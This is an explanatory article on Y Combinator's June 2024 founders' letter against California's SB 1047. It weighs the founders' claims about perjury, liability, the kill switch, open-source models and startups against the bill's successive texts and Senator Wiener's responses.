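# Y Combinator's June 2024 founders' letter against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

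## The bill in June 2024 and how the founders' letter came about

In June 2024 the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 100 founders of AI startups wrote to California lawmakers to oppose Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wanted developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. Wiener replied on 1 July that several of the founders' claims were false, especially the claim that developers could go to jail. The legislature passed an amended version of the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

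The two sides disagreed about policy and about what the bill required. The second disagreement is hard to settle because the bill's text changed several times during the year, including in the week of the letter.

### The text of 18 June

Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and proposed substantial amendments. The CalMatters transcript shows that Wiener accepted them at the hearing, and the committee approved the bill 8 to 0. The committee's staff had included the new wording in their analysis for members, *SB 1047* (2024). The founders wrote their letter within days of the hearing, so the amended version is the one to compare with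 it.

The bill imposed duties only on developers of "covered models". A developer could create one by training a model from scratch, if the training used both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. (An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale.) A developer could also create one by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Committee staff estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill concerned models that nobody had yet released. From 2027 a new state office could change the computing thresholds by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

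The bill counted copies of a covered model as derivative models, along with versions modified using less computing power than the fine-tuning threshold. The original developer also had to account for the risks of these derivatives. Under the bill, a startup that adapted another company's large model in the ordinary way was not a "developer" and had no obligations to the state.

The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did them, and other harms of comparable severity.

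Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to name the tests that would show this. Reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty under the bill. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. An earlier draft had required developers to "refrain" from doing so. After looking the verb up in Merriam-Webster, committee staff worried that it might only oblige a company to try its best, so they replaced it with a plain prohibition.

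The shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch", covered the training of a model, the model itself, and any derivatives the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. Staff explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, without changing the model itself.

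The bill also required the developer to certify compliance to the state, under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and every year for as long as it stayed in use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certification. It had to describe the critical harms the model might cause, assess the risk that the safety protocol would be insufficient, and explain how the signer had checked the company's compliance. From 2028 the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. The developer had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work), within 72 hours.

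These documents would go to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Government Operations Agency. The division would review certifications, issue guidance, accredit the auditors, charge fees to cover its costs and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. A five-member board would supervise it, with one seat each for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community, who build and share software that anyone may use and modify.

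The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court for damages or an order to shut down or delete the model, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. Wiener had promised to rework enforcement with the Judiciary Committee, the next to consider the bill.

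The founders objected less to the remaining provisions. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations. The state would also plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener presented as a benefit to startups and researchers who could not afford their own.

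The committee's June rewrite eased some demands on developers and added others. It narrowed the shutdown requirement but made outside audits, previously optional, compulsory. It also removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer escape most of the bill by certifying in advance that a model would lack dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that this exemption was a catch-22, since a company would have to vouch for a model before training it, and the committee agreed that the provision was confused. Overall, the committee's staff judged the bill's demands "not onerous" and wrote that it would not create exorbitant costs for startups wishing to train large models.

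### The sponsors and Y Combinator

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that in 2023 organized a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Encode Justice is a youth organization that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security California Action focuses on incomes and the power of large corporations, so the bill's public computing cluster fits its agenda better than extinction risk does. The Service Employees International Union's California council also supported the bill, as did a number of small AI companies and safety research groups. The registered opponents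 were mostly trade associations and, as of 18 June, did not yet include Y Combinator.

Y Combinator invests in very young companies in return for a share of them and coaches their founders through the first months. Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe went through its program. Garry Tan was its president and chief executive, and Luther Lowe ran its public policy work. About half of its startups were in AI, but few could have expected to spend $100 million training a model, so Y Combinator's interest in the bill was mostly indirect. Young companies often build their products on larger developers' models. An open-source model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify, lets them do this without depending on a competitor. Lowe argued that the bill could hold back emerging AI companies even though it was aimed at the largest models.

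The incubator had only recently taken up this kind of politics. On 22 May Tan gave an interview to The Economic Club of Washington, D.C., published as *Executive Conversation* (2024), in which the moderator remarked that the club did not often hear from the startup community. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) said the purpose of his recent lobbying in Washington was to be "the voice of little tech", and listed open-source AI among the subjects he had raised with both parties and the White House. By "little tech" he meant startups, as opposed to the handful of giant companies that he thought had too much power in the economy and in Washington. But Meta and Google also wrote to lawmakers against SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

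### The letter

Politico made the founders' letter public on 21 June. It was addressed to Wiener and to Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose Privacy Committee had just approved the bill, and Ash Kalra, whose Judiciary Committee was to hear it next. Wiener was still committed to changing the enforcement provisions, so the founders had a chance to influence them.

By Lowe's account, the letter arose among the founders themselves in under 48 hours. That may well be true of the signatures, but opposition to the bill had begun earlier. Two weeks before the letter, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that Silicon Valley AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their efforts to stop the bill. On 19 June, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024), *What You Need to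 Know About SB 1047*, which said the bill would make developers legally liable for what others did with their models. Investors were therefore already arguing publicly against the bill when founders signed the letter on 20 or 21 June.

Accounts differ on who signed. The Markup counted more than 130 startup founders. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), relying on Politico, gave a figure of roughly 140 startups, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* described a list of over 140 companies, some of them in healthcare and finance. From the New World, a newsletter campaigning against the bill, also reported over 140 startups. Startups often have two or three founders, so a full list of founders should be longer than the list of their companies, but here it is slightly shorter. Probably most signatories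 were founders signing on behalf of a company, and reporters described the same list in different ways. "About 140 startups" is probably close, but the exact number is unsettled.

The founders acknowledged the state's commitment to safe and ethical AI and, as ITPro reported, welcomed the amendments so far, but said that their core concerns remained. They wrote that the bill could "inadvertently threaten the vibrancy of California's technology economy and undermine competition". Their underlying principle was that responsibility for misuse should lie with the people who misuse a tool. In their view, developers cannot foresee every application of a model, and holding them liable for applications they never intended would discourage investment and research. The founders wanted a "more balanced approach" that protected society without burdening AI more heavily than earlier technologies. The Markup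 also quotes a harsher warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

Under this general case came the specific objections:

- The bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse, and the penalty of perjury could send them to jail.
- The 10^26 threshold was a fixed number in a field that was still changing, and might say little about how dangerous future models were.
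- Companies outside California would escape the burden, which would encourage developers to leave.
- The kill switch could amount to a ban on open-source AI.
- The wording was so loose that judges could read it however they liked, perhaps even applying it to ordinary software.

### From June to August

Wiener replied through Politico the same day, defending the bill as a reasonable precaution with a "light touch". Ten days later he gave his full answer in an open letter to the leaders of Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Besides the founders' letter, he was answering statements the two firms had made in podcasts, in social media posts and on a website. He accused the firms of spreading "highly inflammatory distortions" to founders who might take them at their word.

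He was harshest about the jail claim, which he called "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He also rejected the claims about new liability for startups, companies fleeing the state and a ban on open source. He partly conceded other points. He said he could understand the worry about the computing threshold, and pointed out that the recent amendments let the Frontier Model Division revise it. He responded to the charge of vagueness by saying that any bill's language could be better and asking for alternative wording.

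That request led to his main complaint about the two firms. Wiener wrote that Y Combinator had been among the first organizations he approached in 2023, before the bill existed, and that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from it and from Andreessen Horowitz. He said neither had offered a realistic alternative for dealing with the risks. This is one party's account, and a senator defending his bill has good reason to present himself as open to suggestions. But the passages of the founders' letter that Wiener and the press quoted partly support him, since they describe what was wrong with the bill and the spirit of a better one but contain no replacement text. Perhaps none could be expected in an open letter that about 140 startups signed in two days, but Y Combinator itself had had most of a year to propose some, if Wiener's dates are right.

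The Judiciary Committee, to which the letter was partly addressed, approved the bill by 9 votes to 1 on 2 July, the day after Wiener's reply, and the Assembly printed another set of amendments on 3 July, according to LegiScan. The argument outside the Capitol grew worse. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is", and compared the fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists to that between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

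On 25 July the two sides met at an AI policy event at Y Combinator's San Francisco headquarters. The guests included Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, thanked Tan as "a fierce advocate for little tech companies" and argued for keeping AI markets open and competitive. Her position suited Y Combinator, which was also at odds with the largest companies.

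Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary interviewed Wiener on stage. He said he was "deeply grateful" to the bill's critics in the open-source community, according to WIRED's report *Open Source AI Has Founders—and the FTC—Buzzing* (2024). Tan, who had predicted that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect" on AI in California, sat in the front row, but the two men did not debate it in public, according to GovTech. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, publicly criticized the bill in a surprise appearance, telling the audience that it missed the mark. Tan still disagreed with Wiener afterward.

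Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) eventually replied to Wiener in a letter dated 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm called his intentions laudable but argued that the bill would not achieve them, would hinder innovation and investment, and would weaken the country's lead in AI. No such reply from Y Combinator is known.

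## Would developers have faced jail or new liability?

The founders objected in principle to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse, and they also criticized the bill's sworn certification. In a passage that Silicon Republic quoted, they wrote that because of the penalty of perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They called this "a standard of product liability no other product in the world suffers from".

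That sentence combines two separate issues, product liability and perjury. Product liability concerns who pays when a product hurts someone, while perjury is lying in a sworn statement. An executive could commit perjury about a model that never hurt anyone, and a catastrophe wouldn't by itself make an executive guilty of perjury. The questions about jail and lawsuits therefore need separate answers, and Wiener's case is stronger on jail than on lawsuits.

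### What the signer would have sworn to

Under the June text, developers could have faced criminal charges for perjury in the certification, but the text did not make it a crime to build a dangerous model or to overlook a way of misusing one. The official digest of the 5 June version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), described this as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the penalty when it rewrote the bill two weeks later.

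The rewrite required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the yearly certification, but it did not specify who had to sign the one due after release. An engineer who had signed nothing could not have committed perjury, whatever the model later did. At a young company, though, the chief technology officer may well be a founder who writes code.

The officer had to swear to things already done, such as tests and document checks, and to judgments about the model's possible harms and the protocol's weaknesses. The officer also had to certify that the company had complied with the bill's requirements, including the duty to put "reasonable" safeguards in place. It is harder to say what would count as a lie in the judgments than in the account of the tests, and harder still in the certification of compliance.

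The 5 June draft had come closer to what the founders feared, because it put the advance certification for the limited duty exemption under penalty of perjury too. The exemption was optional, and a separate clause excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. When the committee deleted the exemption, it also deleted the good-faith clause. Some founders may still have had the older draft in mind, or they may have noticed that the bill no longer expressly protected honest mistakes. The deletion of that clause matters less than it seems to, because California's perjury law already protects honest mistakes.

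### The test in the Penal Code

According to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 118*, a person commits perjury by certifying something under penalty of perjury and willfully stating as true "any material matter which he or she knows to be false". The law firm David P. Shapiro Law gives the punishment under section 126 as two, three or four years' imprisonment. The founders were therefore right that someone could be imprisoned over a certification, but wrong about the reason, which would be knowingly making a false statement about something material.

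Under the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), a prosecutor must prove that the signer knew the statement was false, knew it was under penalty of perjury, and intended to certify falsely. The statement must also be material, meaning roughly that it was likely to influence the outcome. One witness's word is not enough to prove it false. A signer who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if mistaken.

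Wiener told the two firms something similar. He wrote that perjury is an intentional lie, whether on a tax return or a driver's license application. He also wrote, "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury," and said the same of good-faith mistakes and of harms that result from a model.

But he left out section 125. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, that section treats flatly asserting something without knowing whether it is true like telling a deliberate falsehood. Read alone, this looks bad for anyone who has to vouch for a technology that its own makers understand poorly. No chief technology officer knows that a frontier model is safe, so the section raises the question of whether an officer who flatly says it is, and turns out to be wrong, has committed perjury.

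A San Francisco trial judge once read the section that way. Carl Von Tiedeman, on trial over a forged deed, testified that a woman had deceived him by posing as the land's owner. When a lawyer asked whether a photograph showed her, he answered, "Certainly." Prosecutors said it showed someone else and charged him with perjury. The judge told the jury that a false statement made without qualification was enough to convict.

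The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1898. Justice Garoutte wrote in *People v. Von Tiedeman* that the judge's reading removed criminal intent from the crime and would let a jury convict a man who was honestly mistaken. Courts have to read section 125 together with section 118, so the speaker must have made the statement "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true". Swearing to a sincere belief is not perjury, even if the witness was careless in forming it. But a witness who swears to something while knowing that he does not know whether it is true is guilty, even if the statement happens to be true.

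A later appeal court sounded somewhat less forgiving in *People v. Bass* (1959). The defendant had sworn that a doctor gave him a prescription for narcotics, then argued that he had been drunk and had relied on what the form said. Justice Fourt answered that he had at the very least spoken recklessly about a matter he did not know to be true, which "might well constitute perjury". The remark had little bearing on the outcome because the trial court had already found that he lied knowingly, and the opinion expressly distinguished the case from an honest mistake.

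Section 125 gives the founders' worry a little support. An officer who had studied the test results and believed that the company complied would be safe, even if the belief was wrong, but one who signed without reading anything would not. The case is harder if an officer certifies compliance while thinking that nobody can tell whether the safeguards are good enough. The June text did not include a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge", and it did not specify whether the state would accept a certification that contained one. The risk assessments are easier because an honest assessment can include doubts.

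Wiener's "intentional lie" is slightly too narrow, because a person can also commit perjury by swearing to something they know they are ignorant of. But this doesn't mean developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse, because someone who doesn't know about a misuse doesn't swear falsely by leaving it out.

### Two better versions of the worry

Andreessen Horowitz restated the objection on 2 August more carefully than the founders had. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued that the legal standard was willfulness, meaning that a person is willing to do the act and knows the facts. This correction does little to help the firm's argument, because the jury instruction also requires an intent to certify falsely. The firm did not cite Section 125, which would have supported its argument better.

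Its practical argument is stronger. Officers would have to decide which risks to list and how to describe them, without agreed ways to measure any of them. The firm expected them to fear prosecution for leaving out some dire possibility, however unlikely. Their lawyers would tell them to list everything, and the resulting documents would be long, expensive and uninformative. The firm pointed to research on financial disclosure, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure went along with worse decisions by analysts. None of this requires a single conviction. If executives believe they could go to prison, they may behave defensively even when the belief is mistaken. (Of course, a letter telling founders that they could go to jail would tend to spread that belief.)

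The firm added that, to its knowledge, no software developer had ever had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before the product was commercially available. That may be true, but under the June text of the bill, the first certification was due after release.

Andrew Ng's criticism focused on compliance. In Ng (2024), *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he asked how a team could declare under penalty of perjury what harms a model might reasonably cause when leading researchers do not know. The bill also required developers to protect a model in ways "appropriate" to its risks, including risks from sophisticated attackers, and experts disagree about what that means. Ng imagined a developer taking safeguards that seem reasonable today, only for a prosecutor to persuade a jury years later that they were unreasonable.

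This is a real problem, but mainly for civil liability, where an honest belief that the company had met its duties would not by itself protect it. A jury that found the safeguards unreasonable would have found that the company broke its duty of safety, but not that the officer lied about them. Ng partly acknowledged this when he suggested that relying on expert advice could help show "no intent to lie". His argument does have some bearing on section 125, since an officer who cannot understand the duties would have trouble sincerely believing that the company met them.

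Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It also reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision adversarially. The rarity of perjury cases is some comfort to an executive, but it would be a poor defense of the clause if it had actually criminalized bad forecasts.

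### Whether the civil liability was new

Wiener argued that developers already faced a broader risk of lawsuits than the bill would create. Under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, anyone a model injures can sue its developer, large or small. The bill, he wrote, let only the Attorney General sue, and only if the developer of a covered model skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

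Brookings also rightly pointed out that developers already owe the public reasonable care under tort law. But the 5 June text added its duties to those under other law and did not limit existing remedies. Suits by the Attorney General would have come on top of private ones, so the bill would have created a new liability, even if it was narrower than the existing kind.

Wiener was wrong about when the Attorney General could sue. Injunctions and deletion orders required actual harm or an imminent threat and, according to the Assembly committee's summary, so did damages and shutdown orders. The 5 June text put the civil penalty in a separate paragraph without that condition. The committee's reprint of the bill omits the enforcement section, so the 5 June wording probably still stood when Wiener wrote. A company that never wrote a safety protocol could therefore have owed up to 10 percent of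 its model's cost even if nobody was hurt, although courts could not award such penalties for violations before 2026. Brookings also wrote that before August the state could sue over "negligent pre-harm safety practices".

He was right that private parties could not sue to enforce the safety duties. But if the Attorney General sued, the court could award damages, including punitive damages, to "persons aggrieved". Employees could seek relief themselves under the Labor Code if a company retaliated against them for reporting violations.

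Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing tort law was much weaker than Wiener suggested. Contracts govern most software use, and California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely economic loss when a contract covers the matter, as in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), which the firm cited. This rule helps developers when a business customer loses money, but it helps far less with the harms the bill was about, because death is not a purely economic loss and people killed by a weapon have no contract with the company whose model helped make it.

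The firm made a stronger case when it listed what the bill added: protocols, annual reviews, outside audits, penalties that rose to 30 percent for repeat violations, and orders to shut down or delete a model. The state imposed none of these on developers before the bill. In his heading, Wiener denied new liability only "for startups". That narrower claim holds for any company whose models fell below the bill's size thresholds.

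The bill departed from the founders' principle that the person who misuses a model should answer for it. Developers had to guard against "causing or enabling" critical harm, and their duties extended to copies and lightly modified versions held by other people. But the bill did not make them liable for every misuse, because the duties concerned unreasonable risks and reasonable safeguards. The 5 June text also required the new state office to draft model jury instructions about how carefully a developer had investigated the risks, "insofar as reasonably possible given the state-of-the-art", and how its protocol compared with those of similar companies. This partly addressed Ng's fear of hindsight, but the courts' rule-making body was free to ignore the draft.

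### One certification and one attack

Suppose a company releases a covered model in 2027. It has run the tests in its protocol, and the results suggest the model gives attackers little help. The chief technology officer reads the results, believes them, and certifies that the company has complied and that the risk of a critical harm is low. Eight months later, a criminal group uses the model to attack a power grid, causing $700 million in damage.

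If the founders are right, the officer could now go to jail for failing to anticipate the attack. Wiener's reading is that the officer made an incorrect prediction, which is not a crime, and that the state can sue the company only if it neglected its evaluation or precautions. The grid's owners could have sued in any case.

Under the June text and the Penal Code, the attack alone would not make the officer guilty of perjury. A prosecutor would need evidence such as an email showing that the officer knew the tests had failed, or proof that the officer had never looked at them. The company would have to report the incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue, but would have to show that the company had broken a duty, for instance by releasing the model with inadequate safeguards. If a court agreed, it could impose a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a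 $100 million model, and could also award damages. If the precautions had been reasonable, the company would owe nothing under the bill.

The next yearly certification would be riskier for the officer than the first, because after the attack the officer could not honestly repeat last year's reassuring assessment without good reason to think the problem was fixed.

If there had been no attack but the company had never run the tests, it would face no legal consequences on Wiener's account, because there was no catastrophe. Under the June text, the state could still seek the penalty, and an officer who had certified compliance knowing the tests had not been run would have committed perjury.

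### What changed in August

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved a heavily amended bill on 15 August, and the Assembly printed the new text on 19 August, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. Tech Policy Press reported that one of the major changes replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Brookings described the new rule as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Under the amended bill's own terms, nobody could go to jail over a certification, even a false one.

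The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the June text, a developer had to be able to vouch that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Critics had described this as a duty to prove a model safe, but the bill's own definition ruled that out. Reasonable care instead concerns the developer's conduct, and whether it took the precautions that a careful developer would take. Courts have applied that standard for centuries. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigor about safety but more legal certainty. The change also eased the difficulty that the other amendment addressed, because an officer can say much more confidently that the company was careful than that its model is safe.

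Wiener also agreed, at Anthropic's request, to let the Attorney General sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The amended bill roughly matched the description he had given Y Combinator on 1 July.

Defenders of the bill saw the perjury change as a concession to a misunderstanding. Brookings thought it might make little practical difference because people are rarely convicted of perjury. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely called the founders' claim about jail "flatly untrue" and described reasonable care as an even lower standard than the one it replaced.

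Opponents still objected after the bill was amended. On 23 August an industry coalition wrote, in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), that the amendments touched on perjury but left most of its core concerns unaddressed, including "untenable liability risks". Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticized the bill from the start, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that "reasonable care" was still unclear. Users can trick almost any model into giving instructions for a cyberattack, he wrote, and courts would decide case by case which instructions were precise enough to count. On Ball's reading, Anthropic had proposed that liability should depend largely on the quality of a company's safety plan. In the final bill the plan was only one of several things a jury could weigh, and Ball feared that the result would be close to strict liability, under which a developer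 is liable however careful it was. His fear was a prediction about how juries would decide after a disaster, as the bill's wording still required a lack of care.

The founders' jail claim, as written, was false under both the June and August versions of the bill. They could have defensibly said that executives risked prosecution if they certified compliance without an honest basis for believing in it, and that the bill's vague duties made such a basis harder to establish. Their complaint about new civil liability was correct for any company that trained a covered model, but they overstated it by leaving out the bill's tests of reasonableness. Wiener was right about perjury as it applied to honest signers, but wrong to say that the state could act only after a catastrophe. He overlooked the state's power to act earlier, which the August amendments largely removed.

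## Would the bill have harmed open-source AI and startups, or driven companies out of California?

The founders' other warnings were mostly forecasts of how companies would behave under the bill. Nobody can check them directly because the bill never took effect, but each one depended on a reading of the bill's text, and some of those readings were wrong.

### The shutdown requirement

The founders wrote that the kill switch and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot turn the copies off. If the kill switch requirement covered those copies, the company could comply only by never publishing the weights.

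Wiener answered on 1 July that the shutdown requirement covered only models in the developer's control. He believed the bill had "never" required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled, and said a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

The "never" is doubtful. The 8 April version of the bill, published in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and defined "person" as almost any individual or private organization. Read literally, the bill required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' laptops. Wiener plainly didn't intend this. He wrote on 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), that the duty ended once a developer open-sourced a model. But a cautious company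 lawyer would have relied on the bill's text rather than its author's letter.

The California Legislature's 5 June version of the bill replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models released under licenses, such as open-source ones, that the owner does not grant case by case. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the change as a response to the open-source community. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusion hard to interpret, and on 18 June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition again to apply to the covered model and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

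Andreessen Horowitz read "controlled by a developer" as applying only to derivatives, and concluded that developers had to be able to shut down covered models even if they didn't control them. The grammar allows this reading, but the bill's definitions count against it. They classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a developer had to be able to shut down a copy downloaded by a stranger only if the developer controlled that copy. The California Legislature removed the doubt in the final version by adding "controlled by a developer" to "a covered model" as well.

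The firm also argued that a company could not know before training whether a model would be covered, and that hackers could exploit a kill switch. The first argument is weak, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing could tell from its budget whether the model would be covered. The second depends on the switch being inside the model, but the committee had rewritten the clause so that the switch could be in the hardware.

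The kill-switch claim was therefore a fair reading of the bill in April and May, but two amendments had addressed the issue by the time the founders signed their letter.

### Why a company might still keep its weights private

The other half of the founders' sentence, about safety evaluations, has more merit. The developer's assurance had to cover derivatives made by other people, who can modify an open model however they like. *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law Is Bad* argued that nobody has worked out how to make a model that others cannot adapt to harmful uses, and that open models have no known defense against fine-tuning that removes their safety training.

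Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from the bill's supporters. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the original developer stayed responsible until someone fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered. But OpenAI said that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, which the staff treated with caution, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, so those examples would be about one part in 65 million of its training data. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range of changes.

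Wiener wrote in his May letter that a developer that tested its model and found no extremely hazardous capabilities would be "in the clear". Developers would have to take reasonable precautions if they did find such capabilities, but he expected that even the next generation of models probably wouldn't have them. The bill also excluded harms from information that was already public.

This is reassuring about harmless models. But if tests showed a model to be dangerous, the bill would probably have stopped its open release, because it is hard to see what precaution would be enough once anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. The bill's supporters could reply that this was the purpose, since nobody can recall published weights. The underlying disagreement between the two sides was about how soon such models would arrive and whether tests could identify them.

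The *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, put the objection more accurately than the founders had. It conceded that the bill would ban no existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, warned that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. Democrats on the House Science Committee made a similar argument to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas, writing that openness gives small firms access to markets. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* noted that a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had recently declined to endorse restrictions on the availability of powerful models.

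The weight of the concern about open-source AI depends on a handful of companies, because very few can spend $100 million on a model and then give it away. Meta is the obvious example. Andreessen Horowitz listed Meta's Llama 3.1-405B among the models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so the bill could well have covered a successor. A small legal risk may be enough to deter a company that earns little directly from an open release, though this is a guess about Meta's motives.

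Wiener also pointed to the open-source seat on the supervising board and to an advisory committee on open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that neither created any exemptions. It also feared that the committee's guidelines would become extra rules for open models. This is less convincing, because the guidelines on testing were for models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm.

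### What a startup would have owed

The bill had no exemption for startups, although Wiener repeatedly said that it did not apply to them. Whether it covered a company depended on what models the company trained.

A laboratory that spent $150 million on 2 × 10^26 operations would exceed both limits, so its model would be covered. The laboratory would have to meet every duty that the bill placed on developers, whether it had 30 employees or 30,000.

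A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open model in June 2024 would have had no duties under the bill, because no released model had reached 10^26 operations. If it later spent the same amount adapting a covered open model, it could buy about 2.7 × 10^24 operations at the laboratory's prices. That is less than a tenth of the fine-tuning threshold, which would cost about $22.5 million to reach. The startup would still have no duties, but the laboratory that published the model would have to account for the startup's version. The bill would have affected most startups through that laboratory's decision whether to publish.

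(The final version contains an oddity here. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the $2 million version would not have been a derivative, at least until someone combined it with other software. This looks like a drafting slip, since it would have left out exactly the cheap modifications that worried the committee's staff.)

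Andreessen Horowitz insisted that startups were covered, but it misread the bill's definitions twice. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but only fine-tuning above the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations had that effect. It also counted at least three existing models above that threshold as already covered, though the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model.

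The firm was more convincing when it said that some young companies are rich. It reported that several startups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million for training. They would not necessarily spend all of that on computing for one model, but a few could have crossed the bill's threshold. The law firm Orrick (2024) described the bill's targets as those training "the most powerful and well-funded" models, which is more accurate than Wiener's "not startups".

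The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if its training exceeded a set number of operations and cost more than $100 million. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a training run of a given size could fall outside the bill over time. If prices halved, the laboratory's $150 million run would cost $75 million and no longer be covered. Andreessen Horowitz thought the thresholds would catch more companies over time, and compared them to export controls from the 1990s that would treat today's smartphones as supercomputers. That comparison would work if the bill had counted only operations. The R Street coalition complained that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and face no regulation. This is a good objection to the bill as a safety measure, but it is nearly the opposite of the claim that the bill would come to cover startups.

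The founders also called the 10^26 figure a poor guide to the risks of future models. The committee's staff largely agreed. They thought a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be dangerous, and that models at 10^26 might prove harmless.

The April draft tried to measure capability more directly by also covering any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener dropped that test in June and added the $100 million condition. The old test measured danger better, but it would have covered a startup that found a cheap way to match the largest companies' models. So part of what the founders criticized as arbitrary was meant to protect companies like theirs.

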